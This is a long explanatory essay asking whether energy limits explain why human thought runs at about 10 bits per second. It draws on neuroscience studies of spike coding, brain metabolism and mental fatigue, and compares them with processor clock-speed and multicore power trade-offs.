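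The line between computation and communication is hard to draw. In the first version of the audit, computation used 0.2 watts and communication a little over 20 times as much. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had defined computation differently and attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication. Balasubramanian's commentary counts excitatory currents as computation, but it counts the effects that spikes have in receiving cells as communication, and these are largely the same currents.

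It is also unclear where computing happens within a cell. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that in a new environment some dendrites, the branches on which a cell receives its inputs, began to represent the new location before the cell body did. If the branches compute on their own, signals between them are part of a computation. The same could apply to signals between cells, since a network recognises a face by passing signals between its cells. The ratio of 35 to 1 therefore depends on what counts as computation, but extra spikes use extra energy under any definition, which is what matters for speed.

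### Why the cheapest bits come slowly

A cell can save energy by firing rarely, but a cell that never fires conveys no information. William Levy and Robert Baxter looked for the best compromise in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996). They showed that the code that can carry the most information is generally not the best one when energy use is taken into account, and that the best firing rate falls as firing requires more energy.

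A simple version shows why. Divide time into equal slots, in each of which a cell either spikes or stays silent. Silence uses 1 unit of energy, which keeps the cell charged, and a spike uses 100, about the ratio in *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development*. If the cell spikes at random in a fraction *p* of the slots, and no noise garbles the message, each slot carries

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)* bits

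and uses on average

*E(p) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 100 = 1 + 99p* units of energy.

| Slots with a spike | Bits per slot | Energy per slot | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.1 | 96 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 3.3% | 0.21 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10.9 | 23 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

A cell carries the most information when it spikes in half its slots. But reducing its spikes from 50% to 40% of slots loses only 3% of the information and saves 20% of the energy, so the cell conveys more information per unit of energy. A cell that spikes only once in a thousand slots uses nearly all its energy on staying charged and conveys almost no information. Information per unit of energy, *H/E*, is highest between these extremes, where its derivative is zero. This gives (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = *p*, and the solution is about 3.3%. At that rate, each bit uses about 2.5 times less energy than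 at 50%.

This saving reduces the cell's information rate by nearly four-fifths, but other cells can make up the loss. Five cells that each spike in 3.3% of slots together carry about 1.05 bits per slot, slightly more than one cell that spikes in 50% of slots, and use about 21.5 units of energy instead of 50.5. Saving energy therefore favours many slow cells over a few fast ones, but not a low total information rate.

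Energy efficiency also changes slowly around the optimum. When a cell goes from 3.3% to 10%, its information rate more than doubles, while each bit uses only about 14% more energy. If the extra bits were useful, the lower efficiency would be a weak reason not to send them, although the cell's total energy use would rise about two and a half times.

Unlike real cells, which are noisy, this model cell never errs. Treves and Panzeri (1999) doubted that a firing pattern that is ideal without noise would have any particular value when noise is present, and Barta (2019) notes that Levy and Baxter's analysis assumed noiseless cells. Experiments on living synapses are therefore more convincing. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes the same laboratory's earlier work on the synapse that passes signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the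 brain. Currents larger than the natural ones would have transmitted more information, but both larger and smaller currents transmitted less information per unit of energy.

### Four spikes a second

To turn a percentage of slots into a firing rate, we need to know how long a slot lasts. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* gives figures from Zahid Padamsey, who also led the study of food scarcity. A nerve cell can fire at most about 500 times per second, so each slot lasts 2 milliseconds. The cell would carry the most information at about 250 spikes per second, half the maximum, as in the bottom row of the table. The average cell fires about 4 times per second, and the rate that gives the most information per molecule of ATP is under 10 spikes per second.

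Lennie's figures give a similar result. A resting human cortical cell uses 860 million molecules of ATP per second to stay charged, or about 1.7 million per slot, so a spike uses about 1,400 times as much energy as a silent slot. With a ratio of 1,400 instead of 100, the most energy-efficient fraction of slots with a spike falls to about 0.4%, or 2 spikes per second. A noiseless cell would then carry about 19 bits per second. At 250 spikes per second it would carry 500 bits per second, but each bit would use four times as much energy.

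The recorded rate of 4 spikes per second exceeds Lennie's energy budget, however. At 2.4 billion molecules per spike, that rate would take nearly 10 billion molecules per second, about five times the supply of a human cortical cell. Lennie suspects that recordings include too many active cells because electrodes find them more easily. The true average in the human cortex is therefore probably below 4 spikes per second, which is itself far below 250.

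### Why fast axons are expensive

Speed can also mean how quickly a spike arrives. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* notes that the speed of a spike in an axon without insulation grows only with the square root of the axon's diameter. According to Lennie, the energy for each spike grows with the axon's surface area, and so in direct proportion to its diameter. An axon that carries spikes twice as fast therefore has to be four times as thick, which takes four times the energy per spike and sixteen times the volume.

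Many axons have a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator that makes spikes travel several times faster than in a bare axon of the same diameter. Lennie estimates that a spike in a myelinated axon uses 76% as much energy as one in a bare axon. Myelin therefore improves both speed and energy use, though the sheath takes up space and other cells have to build it.

Thicker axons also tend to fire more often. In a 2009 study of the optic nerve, János Perge, Peter Sterling, Balasubramanian and colleagues concluded that firing rate rises roughly in proportion to an axon's diameter. The volume of the axon, and of the mitochondria that make its ATP, rises with the square of the diameter, so doubling the firing rate takes about four times the space and energy capacity. Most axons in the nerve are thin. Sterling and Simon Laughlin later generalized this into a principle of brain design, that information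 should be sent at the lowest acceptable rate. The commentary on Vocal adds that an axon's thickness may depend largely on the need to supply its synapses, so the extra energy may be needed for the synapses rather than the axon itself.

A thin axon delays each spike but does not by itself limit how many spikes it can carry per second. Slow conduction could therefore lengthen a person's reaction time without lowering the rate of conscious thought, if the brain could work on several choices at once.

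### Fast and slow flies

Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, measured information and estimated energy use in the same cells. They compared two species of fruit fly with the blowfly and the flesh fly, which are larger and more vigorous fliers. In each species, they used an electrode to record from the same type of light-sensitive cell while showing the fly the same random flicker many times. They took the average response as the signal and the variation around it as the noise, then used Shannon's formula to calculate the information rate in bits per second. They estimated energy use from the cell's voltage and electrical resistance, which indicate how many ions flow through its membrane. For the blowfly, the estimate was 7 billion molecules of ATP per second, close to the 6.5 billion implied by the oxygen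 the retina uses.

In bright light, the cells carried about 200 bits per second in one fruit fly species, 510 in the other, 955 in the blowfly and 1,130 in the flesh fly. The flesh fly's cells carried about five times as much information as those of the slowest fruit fly and used about 25 times as much energy. Energy use rose roughly as the information rate to the power 1.7, so a cell with twice the maximum information rate needs about 3.2 times the energy. Niven and colleagues call the exponent preliminary because it is based on only four species.

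Within a single cell, the pattern reverses. As the light gets brighter, the cell carries more bits and uses less energy on each, three to ten times less over the range Niven and colleagues tested. This is largely because keeping the cell charged takes about a fifth of its maximum consumption even in the dark. The high energy use comes from having the capacity to go fast. At the same information rate, a blowfly's cell uses about ten times as much energy as a fruit fly's slower cell. Niven and colleagues compare this with a Porsche, which uses three times as much fuel as a Honda Civic even in city traffic.

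Capacity that an animal doesn't need therefore wastes a lot of energy, and evolution should reduce it. Slow-flying crane flies do have slow photoreceptors, and in male blowflies the cells that face forward, towards approaching objects, carry more information than those that face sideways. Both energy and the animal's needs seem to shape these cells, so the fly results do not favour the trade-off explanation over the view that the existing speed is enough. They do show that a less efficient design is possible. A mutation that removes one type of potassium channel from a fruit fly's photoreceptors makes them use more energy per bit, so the normal cell is nearer the efficient frontier.

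Another comparison found diminishing returns in a cell that fires spikes. According to *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code*, a motion-sensitive cell carries 20% more information in blowflies than in flesh flies but fires about 45% more spikes, so each spike carries about 17% less information.

### What mice lose when food is scarce

Comparisons between species cannot show whether nerve cells adjust when energy is scarce, so Padamsey and colleagues tested this in adult male mice. They restricted one group's food for two to three weeks, until the mice were down to 85% of their body weight, and let another group eat freely. All the mice ate their fill before the recordings, to separate the effects of long-term scarcity from those of immediate hunger. The researchers then recorded from the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

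In the underfed mice, excitatory currents were 29% smaller, and reversing them took 29% less ATP. But the cells fired at the same rate as those of the other mice. Their electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. In a separate test with a fluorescent ATP sensor, the underfed mice also used ATP more slowly.

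The energy saving reduced precision, because a cell close to its threshold is more likely to fire in response to a random fluctuation. Cells in this part of the cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice they responded to a 32% wider range of angles. The mice were also worse at telling similar patterns apart. Doses of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat reserves, restored the precision.

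The effect may depend on sex. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* reports that cells in underfed males became 27% less selective for angle. The 13% drop in females was not statistically significant.

The mouse experiments show that behaviour can shift when a trade-off changes, at least in males. When fuel became scarcer, cells used less of it and the animals saw less precisely, but the firing rate stayed the same. Less precise responses presumably carry fewer bits, so information throughput may have fallen too. The experiments did not test whether the mice took longer to make decisions.

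### Models that include energy

Theorists have also asked whether a model of the cortex looks more realistic when its activity is penalized. One feature they try to reproduce is how large groups of cells in the visual cortex respond to natural images. The cells' joint activity can be broken down into independent patterns, and the variance of the *n*th largest is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, a relation called a power law. If the variance fell faster with *n*, the cells would represent less of the fine detail, but if it fell more slowly, even a tiny change in the image would produce a very different response. Earlier researchers proposed that the cortex keeps the decline just steep enough to avoid this and remain robust against noise.

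Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, proved that in their model, a decoder could estimate the stimulus just as accurately if the decline were gentler than the real one, because the large patterns would remain intact. But a gentler decline requires more activity. When they subtracted a penalty for activity from the accuracy, the slope found in the cortex gave the best result.

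This works with almost any penalty that grows with activity, even a very small one, so the result is robust. But it is weak evidence that a brain sacrifices performance to save energy, because the extra activity in this model would not have improved accuracy. The penalty is also abstract, and Tatsukawa and Teramae did not try to calculate it in ATP.

In *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, Koren and Panzeri (2026) optimised one simulated network to represent a signal accurately and another to do the same with a penalty for spikes. Both tracked the signal about equally well. The penalised network fired slightly less, and its cells' firing varied from trial to trial about as much as that of real cortical cells, while firing in the other network varied about half as much.

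Koren and Panzeri also discuss correlated firing, which saving energy does not explain. Cortical cells often fire in correlated ways that reduce the information the group carries, yet in mice these correlations were stronger when the animal judged correctly. This may be because signals that arrive together are more likely to make the next cell fire. If so, a code that maximised bits per unit of energy within one group of cells might fail to get those bits to the next group.

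### From one cell to a whole person

There is strong evidence that energy limits the speed of single nerve cells, but these cells are still fast compared with the conscious rate of about 10 bits per second. Levy and Calvert calculate that a cortical cell working at its most efficient would carry more than 7 bits per second, so two such cells could in principle carry information as fast as a skilled typist expresses it. The slowest of the fly photoreceptors carries 200 bits per second.

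The limit on total activity is even less restrictive. One in 312 of Lennie's 19 billion cortical cells, or about 60 million, can send strong signals at once. If each carried one bit per second that no other cell carried, the total would be 60 million bits per second. Real cells duplicate one another's signals, but duplication and noise would have to remove all but one part in six million of this information to bring the total down to 10 bits per second.

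Lennie argued that the scarcity of spikes limits the range of tasks people can do, and that it may explain why the brain needs attention to direct energy to the regions that a task requires. But he wrote that it doesn't imply that people can do only one or a few tasks at a time.

Levy and Baxter's argument makes the gap harder to explain, because it favours many slow cells working in parallel, and together these can have a high total rate, as they do in the visual system. Energy could explain slow thought only if each additional bit of deliberate choice required a very large number of additional spikes. Recordings from single cells cannot show how many spikes a bit requires, but measuring how much fuel the whole brain uses while it works might.

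## Does thinking harder use enough energy to explain the slow rate?

Many people explain slow thought by its energy use. They argue that habits use little energy because they run on well-established connections, whereas deliberate thought uses more glucose because it has to hold things in mind, compare them and check for errors. A brain that evolved amid food shortages would therefore keep deliberation slow and brief. Philipp Haueis of Bielefeld University makes a similar point in AlphaGalileo's *Thinking Takes Energy*. Once people understand that thinking takes energy, he says, "we also better understand why attention is limited".

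If energy limits deliberate thought, the brain should use much more of it when working on a hard problem than at rest.

### A rise of about 5%

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, conclude that goal-directed thinking adds only about 5% to what the resting brain uses.

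They took this figure from the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle, who wrote in *Two views of brain function* that the increase is "often less than 5%". His evidence was mostly local changes in blood flow, which he added rarely alter the total for the whole brain. The 5% is therefore closer to a ceiling than to an average. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, found only a few studies that reported a whole-brain figure, and the results ranged from a 10% increase to no significant change. Single regions can change by up to 50%, but others become less active at the same time, mainly those in the default mode network, a group of regions most active when people daydream.

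Five per cent of the brain's energy is about 1% of the body's. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that reading in a chair takes the same energy as sitting, or barely more, while slow walking doubles the body's resting consumption. Researchers who measured chess players during a match found that they did not use significantly more energy than when sitting at rest, despite a popular story that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments.

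### What the scanners measure

Positron emission tomography (PET) uses an injection of slightly altered, radioactively labelled glucose. Brain cells absorb it like ordinary glucose but cannot process it past the first chemical steps, so it builds up where cells take in the most glucose, and the scanner detects its radiation. PET measures how much glucose each region took in, but not what happened to it afterwards. A cell makes 30 to 32 molecules of ATP from each glucose molecule it burns completely, but only 2 from the early steps, which need no oxygen. During a task, local glucose use rises by more than oxygen use, so PET can overstate the increase in energy use.

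Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. When cells become active, blood flow to them increases more than their oxygen use does, so the blood there becomes richer in oxygen, which changes the magnetic signal. fMRI compares two conditions and doesn't normally give an absolute figure for energy. It can even get the direction of a change wrong. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, found that oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the fMRI signal in about 40% of the small blocks of tissue where that signal changed during various tasks.

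A cruder method measures the oxygen use of the whole brain. Researchers measure how much oxygen the blood loses on its way through the brain and multiply this by the blood flow. *Where Is the Oxygen?* describes how Seymour Kety used this method to estimate that the brain uses about 50 millilitres of oxygen per minute, a fifth of what the resting body uses. Raichle credits Kety, Louis Sokoloff and their colleagues with first noticing, more than 50 years earlier, that tasks barely affect the brain's total oxygen use.

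All these comparisons are limited because a person resting in a scanner is still thinking. Raichle presumes that resting participants are conscious and mostly daydreaming. The 5% is therefore the difference between hard thinking and idle thinking, and the total energy used by conscious thought could be much larger. Raichle lists as an open question how the brain distributes the "striking overall increase" in energy use that comes with waking up. But a daydreamer uses that energy too, so it doesn't explain why concentrated thought is slow.

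Some of the brain's constant energy use may make thinking faster. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a much quieter resting brain would save energy but be slow to start a task, whereas a busy one can increase its local computation quickly with little extra energy. This would be a trade-off between energy and speed, but it concerns how soon a person can start, not how many choices they then make per second.

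### The energy in ten bits

Sending information takes energy too, but at 10 bits per second it takes almost none. Experiments on the blowfly's retina suggest that sending a bit as spikes, or as the graded voltage of a light-sensitive cell, uses 1 million to 10 million molecules of ATP. Sending a bit across a single synapse takes less, though published figures vary from about 10,000 molecules to the "more than 100,000" that Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) cite.

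Even at 10 million molecules per bit, the typist's 10 bits per second would need only 100 million molecules per second, about a twentieth of the supply of one cortical cell. The whole brain, running on 20 watts, makes roughly 10²⁰ molecules per second, a trillion times what the typing would need.

The scanner results imply that each bit uses far more energy. Five per cent of 20 watts is 1 watt, and a watt of glucose, if cells burn it completely, makes about 6 × 10¹⁸ molecules of ATP per second. If that extra watt supports 10 bits per second, each bit uses 6 × 10¹⁷ molecules, which is 60 billion times the transmission estimate. At Lennie's 2.4 billion molecules per spike, that is enough for about 250 million spikes per bit. The energy must therefore go into the computation behind each choice, such as recognising the letters on the page or considering moves that a chess player then rejects.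 The brain uses much more energy than this to keep its machinery running between choices.

Whether this energy limits the rate depends on how much more of it faster thinking would use. If the extra energy rises in proportion to the rate, thinking at 20 bits per second instead of 10 would take one more watt, about 1% of the resting body's consumption. Thinking at 100 bits per second would take nine more watts, nearly half of what the whole brain uses now. On this assumption, energy could help to explain why people don't think ten times faster, but it seems a weak explanation for why they don't think twice as fast.

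The assumption of proportionality may be wrong, though. Jamadar and colleagues describe a combined PET and MRI experiment in which the link between glucose use and communication among brain regions changed most when participants went from rest to the easy version of a task, and changed little more when the task got harder. That suggests extra effort takes little additional energy once a person has started, but a harder task isn't necessarily a faster one. *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment* warns against assuming that a given level of task difficulty uses a fixed amount of energy. A better experiment would measure the whole brain's fuel use while the same people did the same task at 2, 5 and 10 bits per second. Neither Jamadar and colleagues nor Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka describe such an experiment.

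The brain's glucose use can also change while performance stays the same. In *Methylphenidate Decreased the Amount of Glucose Needed by the Brain*, Volkow, Fowler and colleagues (2008) gave healthy adults a stimulant and scanned them with PET during a task that held accuracy constant. The drug reduced the glucose their brains used. An undrugged brain therefore seems to use more glucose than the task requires, unless using less impairs something else, such as the ability to notice things outside the task.

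### Owning a faster brain

Comparing a task with rest measures the extra energy needed to use an existing brain harder, but not the energy needed to have a brain that could go faster. In the fly's eye, most of the extra energy went to having the capacity for speed. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka make a similar distinction, arguing that thinking uses little extra energy partly because evolution has already made the brain so efficient, and that selection has probably acted more strongly on the brain's structure than on how eagerly animals use it.

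If the machinery for deliberate choice followed the flies' rule, doubling its speed would take about 3.2 times the energy. If it now uses 1 of the brain's 20 watts, that would mean another 2.2 watts, or about 2% of the body's resting consumption. If it uses 10 watts, that would mean another 22 watts, more than the whole brain uses now. Nobody knows which figure is closer, or whether the flies' rule applies to human thought. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling in the regions that expanded most in human evolution uses up to 67% more energy than in the older sensory and motor regions, so machinery for complex thought may use an unusually large amount of energy.

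The best remaining energy explanation is therefore the upkeep of a faster brain. The evidence is a poor fit for the popular argument that people think slowly because each hard thought uses so much energy.

### Could 5% matter to a hungry ancestor?

Zahid Padamsey replies that a small increase adds up. According to Quanta Magazine, 20 days of constant focus at 5% extra would use an additional day's worth of the brain's normal energy, which could determine whether someone survives when food is scarce. Padamsey thinks people feel fatigue because they evolved to be "very stingy systems", not because they have run out of calories.

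The calculation is correct, but the amount of energy is small. One watt for 20 days comes to about 410 kilocalories. The resting body uses about 100 watts and slow walking doubles that, so the same energy would fuel roughly five hours of slow walking. That is about 15 minutes of walking per day for someone who concentrates day and night. An ancestor whose careful thinking saved that much walking each day would have recovered the energy it used. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka add that refraining from thought saves little, because the mind wanders instead. Such a small saving could have kept thought slow only if faster thought brought almost no benefit.

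Animal experiments offer better support for the idea that brains limit their own performance. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) describes work in which researchers artificially released the limit on energy production in the memory circuits of flies and mice, which improved the animals' long-term memory. Starving flies stop forming the kind of long-term memory that uses the most energy. These results suggest that some brains perform below what their cells could support, even when food is plentiful. However, the experiments tested memory storage, and nobody has yet made an animal decide faster in this way.

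### Is a tired mind short of fuel?

Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that other researchers could not replicate the benefit of glucose claimed by the best-known version of the fuel argument, which holds that self-control uses up glucose and that a sugary drink restores it. They also report that some researchers now doubt whether self-control runs down in the way the experiments had suggested. The fall in glucose during mental work is also far smaller than the amount of glucose needed to improve people's performance. The fuel argument is probably appealing because hard thinking feels tiring.

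Critics also objected that vision uses a lot of energy, so if a fuel shortage caused the feeling of effort, "seeing would feel effortful". *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy*, which defends the glucose account, replies that strong visual stimulation does lower glucose in the visual cortex, whether or not people feel it. But this reply weakens the account, because a drop in glucose that people don't feel is a poor explanation for the feeling of effort.

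Local shortages are still possible. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal studies in which glucose fell in particular brain regions during cognitive tasks while blood glucose held steady. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation for Brain Fatigue* goes much further and calls brain fatigue "a state of cellular energy crisis". On this account, cells use ATP faster than they can replace it, and one of the breakdown products, adenosine, makes people drowsy. This may explain sleepiness well, but a brain-wide crisis is hard to reconcile with the brain's total fuel use, which barely changes.

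Fatigue might instead come from a build-up of waste. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had people do either demanding or easy mental tasks for most of a day and scanned them several times with magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the concentration of chemicals in living tissue. The demanding group had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex but not in the visual cortex (Möller, 2022, *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*). Glutamate is the main chemical messenger that excites nerve cells, and too much of it outside cells is toxic. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that control becomes harder to sustain because the brain has to clear the excess glutamate.

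The difference appeared in only one of the two regions, which counts in the proposal's favour. But the scanner measures all the glutamate in a block of tissue, and nearly all of it is normally inside cells, where it does no harm. Möller therefore examines whether a build-up outside the cells fits with what is known about how glutamate moves in and out of them. Fatigue may also not require mental control, since *Neural fatigue by passive induction* reports that people became mentally tired just from repeated exposure to flickering lines.

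Whichever account is right, fatigue explains why people stop thinking hard, but not why they think slowly when fresh. The record-holding card memoriser studied the deck for less than 13 seconds, which is far too short to exhaust a fuel supply or accumulate a day's worth of glutamate.

### Effort as a missed opportunity

Robert Kurzban and colleagues think that effort feels unpleasant because of its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, and not because it uses fuel. As *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (Christie and Schrater, 2015) summarises the idea, concentrating on one task prevents a person from using the same limited mental resources for another, and fatigue is the signal to switch to something more worthwhile. This would explain why the same dull report is more tiring when there is a telephone on the desk.

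Amitai Shenhav and colleagues use a similar idea in their theory of control. They propose that people exert as much mental control as the expected reward justifies after subtracting a penalty that grows with the amount of control. They attribute much of this penalty to the limited number of demanding tasks a person can do at once, so using mental machinery for one task makes it unavailable for others.

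Otto and colleagues compare such theories using a memory test called the N-back. Participants watch a stream of letters and say whether each matches the letter N places earlier. As N rises, people report more effort, and they will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. Studies also found that opportunity costs partly explain changes in fatigue and boredom.

The N-back is hard to explain with this theory, however. If the best alternative is daydreaming, it is worth the same whether N is 2 or 3, so both versions should feel equally tiring, but the 3-back feels more tiring. Defenders can reply that the 3-back leaves less capacity for daydreaming than the 2-back. Otto and colleagues suggest that this makes the theory too flexible, because the alternative could be defined to fit almost any result.

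A different theory counts effort in bits. It compares how likely a person was to take each action before thinking, *p(a)*, with how likely the person is to take it afterwards, *q(a)*:

*D = Σ q(a) log₂ [q(a)/p(a)]*

If eight keys are equally likely and a person settles on one, *D* is 3 bits. If habit already gave that key a 93% chance, *D* is only about 0.1 bits, and if habit gave it a 1% chance, *D* is 6.6 bits. This captures why habits are easy to follow and hard to override. Supporters of a penalty on *D* point to the energy that nerve cells use for each bit. But transmission uses almost none of the brain's energy, so they would have to show that the computation behind a choice grows with *D*.

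A third theory treats the brain as a network that needs input signals to enter certain patterns of activity, and holds that demanding thoughts correspond to patterns that are hard to reach. Researchers can estimate how much input a pattern requires from brain scans that map the connections between regions. They call this "energy", a control theory term for the total strength of the input signals, not calories. They would need separate measurements to show that the brain burns more calories when this energy is higher.

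The opportunity-cost theories also assume the limit that needs explaining. If a person could run a thousand deliberate thoughts side by side, reading the report would not prevent anything else, and effort would have a much lower opportunity cost. These theories can explain why people are reluctant to use their 10 bits per second on dull tasks, but not why they have only one slow stream of thought.

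### Does consciousness depend on how the brain supplies energy?

Pollard-Wright (2026), in *A systems-level energetic framework for conscious processing*, suggests that conscious processing depends on how well the brain coordinates the production and use of energy across distant regions, as well as on how much energy it has. She cites an experiment in which mild metabolic stress disrupted the formation of coordinated groups of cells during fast brain rhythms. This shows that coordination needs energy, which few would dispute. She acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for her larger claim about consciousness, and she sets out what results would count against it. The proposal also makes no prediction about how many bits per second a person can express.

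Haueis's remark about attention comes from a 2025 paper with David Colaço on why models of the mind should consider metabolism. The paper is about modelling, so the remark is a suggestion to investigate, not an experimental result. Jamadar and colleagues also argue that species balance energy use against complex behaviour in different ways, but they say much of this work rests on models and needs new experiments.

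*On the coupling and decoupling of mind wandering and perception* reports that when a visual task became more demanding, metabolism in part of the default mode network fell, and that this fall was linked to how much participants' minds wandered. It attributes this to perception and daydreaming competing for a limited supply of energy. But the same pattern would appear if a demanding task interrupted daydreaming and the idle cells then needed less energy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the energy supply and see whether people could then daydream more without seeing less.

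## How do engineers trade speed against energy and stability?

Energy use alone doesn't seem to explain why people think so slowly. But a faster machine may also be less reliable or harder to control, and together these drawbacks can be a good reason to build a slower one. Engineers can quantify some of these trade-offs, so we can ask whether someone designing a mind on a tight budget would make it think at 10 bits per second.

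### Where speed, energy and stability fit

Del Giudice and Crespi meant their four properties (performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility) to describe machines as well as brains. Energy use belongs under efficiency, but processing power is harder to place. Extra processing power can count as efficiency, because it lets a system finish the same job sooner and time is a resource. It can also count as performance, because it may let the system do a job it otherwise couldn't. Efficiency and performance are hard to separate in hearing. Nerve cells have to fire fast to represent a high-pitched sound, so the cells for hearing fire faster than those for sight or smell and have thicker axons, which use more energy.

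Del Giudice and Crespi's framework puts stability under robustness but doesn't distinguish between two kinds of stability. One is stability in the control sense, which a feedback loop can have or lack. Feedback loops are one way to make a system robust. The other is the ability to hold a goal against distraction, which they also treat as robustness.

Robustness often takes time. A system can reduce its errors by averaging several noisy measurements, but if the noise is independent, halving the error takes four times as many measurements, which requires either four times as long or four times as many sensors. Engineers also add spare parts and make components stronger than normal use requires. Del Giudice and Crespi cite estimates that muscle, bone and lung can handle 2 to 10 times their normal load and that nerve circuits have a similar margin, though they warn that these figures are rough.

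Zheng and Meister doubt that thought is slow because the brain repeats its work to make up for unreliable nerve cells. A single cell deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey can, and the brain keeps few duplicates, so a small stroke can leave a person blind in one part of the visual field. This is good evidence against spare copies of cells, but the brain could still guard against errors by gathering evidence for longer before it commits to a choice. People and other animals make more mistakes when they hurry, but information throughput already accounts for mistakes, so someone who gives up accuracy for speed may end up with the same number of bits per second.

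Comparisons between people can also hide a trade-off. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to use less glucose while solving problems, especially easy ones, so they seem to perform better and save energy too. Del Giudice and Crespi attribute this to better-insulated nerve fibres, which carry signals more accurately and use less energy. Because brains differ in efficiency, such comparisons can't show whether faster thought would use more energy in any one brain.

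### Why clock speeds levelled off

A computer chip works in step with a clock, and at each tick some of its transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, change state. Each change moves a little electric charge, which takes energy. As *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) notes, the power this uses grows with the clock speed and with the square of the supply voltage:

*P = αCV²f*

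*f* is the clock speed, *V* is the voltage, *C* is the charge the circuits hold per volt, and *α* is the fraction of the circuits that switch at each tick. Doubling the clock speed alone doubles the power. But a transistor usually needs a higher voltage to switch faster. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, power rises with the cube of the speed, so doubling the speed multiplies the power by 2 × 2², or 8.

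For about three decades, chip makers avoided this problem by shrinking transistors. According to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024), Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM found in the early 1970s that each new generation of transistor took half the area and half the power of the last. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without getting hotter.

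Dennard scaling worked only while the voltage kept falling. According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), Dennard's rule called for a cut of 30% per generation, but manufacturers managed about 15%. Since power depends on the square of the voltage, each generation used nearly 1.5 times as much power per unit of area as it would have under the rule. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and they leak more if designers lower the voltage at which they turn on. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) reports that Dennard scaling ended because voltage and current could not keep dropping without making chips unreliable.

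*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown to about 2006 and puts the practical limit on clock speed at around 4 GHz, or 4 billion ticks per second. Heat had already led Intel to cancel two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004. Clock speeds have since risen slowly, from 3 GHz in 2008 to between 5 and 6 GHz in 2022, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022).

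Many chips now hold more transistors than they can power at once, and engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". The cortex seems to have a similar problem, since Lennie estimated that its energy budget lets only a small fraction of its cells send strong signals at once.

### Two slow cores for one fast one

Chip makers responded by adding cores, which are complete processors on the same chip, instead of making one core faster. Two cores at half speed do as much work per second as one core at full speed, if the job divides evenly between them. At half the clock speed, each core can run at about half the voltage, so it uses about ½ × (½)², or one-eighth, of the power, and the two cores together use about a quarter.

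Real circuits save a little less. Vesterbacka, in *Low Power Electronics*, reproduces figures that Chandrakasan and Brodersen published in 1995 for four versions of a circuit, all with the same throughput:

| Design | Voltage | Relative area | Relative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at full speed | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two units at half speed | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| One unit split into stages | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
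| Both methods together | 2 | 3.7 | 0.20 |

Halving the speed allowed the voltage to fall only to 58%, not 50%, and the wiring that split and rejoined the work brought the total capacitance (the charge held per volt) to 2.15 times the original instead of twice. The power is therefore 2.15 × 0.58² × ½, or 0.36 times the original. In the third design, called a pipeline, work passes through stages as on an assembly line, so each stage has longer to finish its part. Chandrakasan, Sheng and Brodersen (1992) had already proposed running portable devices at the lowest possible voltage while maintaining their throughput.

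*45-year CPU evolution* (2018) similarly compares one core running 20% faster than normal with two cores running 20% slower. By the cube rule, the fast core uses 1.73 times the normal power (1.2³) and does at most 1.2 times the work. The two slow cores together use 1.02 times the normal power (2 × 0.8³) and do up to 1.6 times the work.

The saving has drawbacks. The two half-speed units take up 3.4 times the area, and each takes twice as long to finish an item, so each result arrives later even though the circuit finishes as many items per second. Many jobs also can't be split up completely. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, adding cores can never make the whole job more than ten times faster.

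### Why the chip argument doesn't favour a slow serial stage

The cube rule doesn't apply directly to nerve cells, because a cell can't lower the voltage of its spikes when it fires less often. The more general argument does apply, as long as power rises faster than speed. If power grows as speed to the power *k*, then *n* units at 1/*n* of the speed use

*n*¹⁻*ᵏ*

times the power of a single fast unit. With two units, the cube rule gives one-quarter. With the exponent of about 1.7 that Niven and colleagues estimated for flies' eyes, two half-speed cells would use about 62% as much energy as one fast cell, assuming they don't repeat each other's signals. An exponent of 1 would save nothing.

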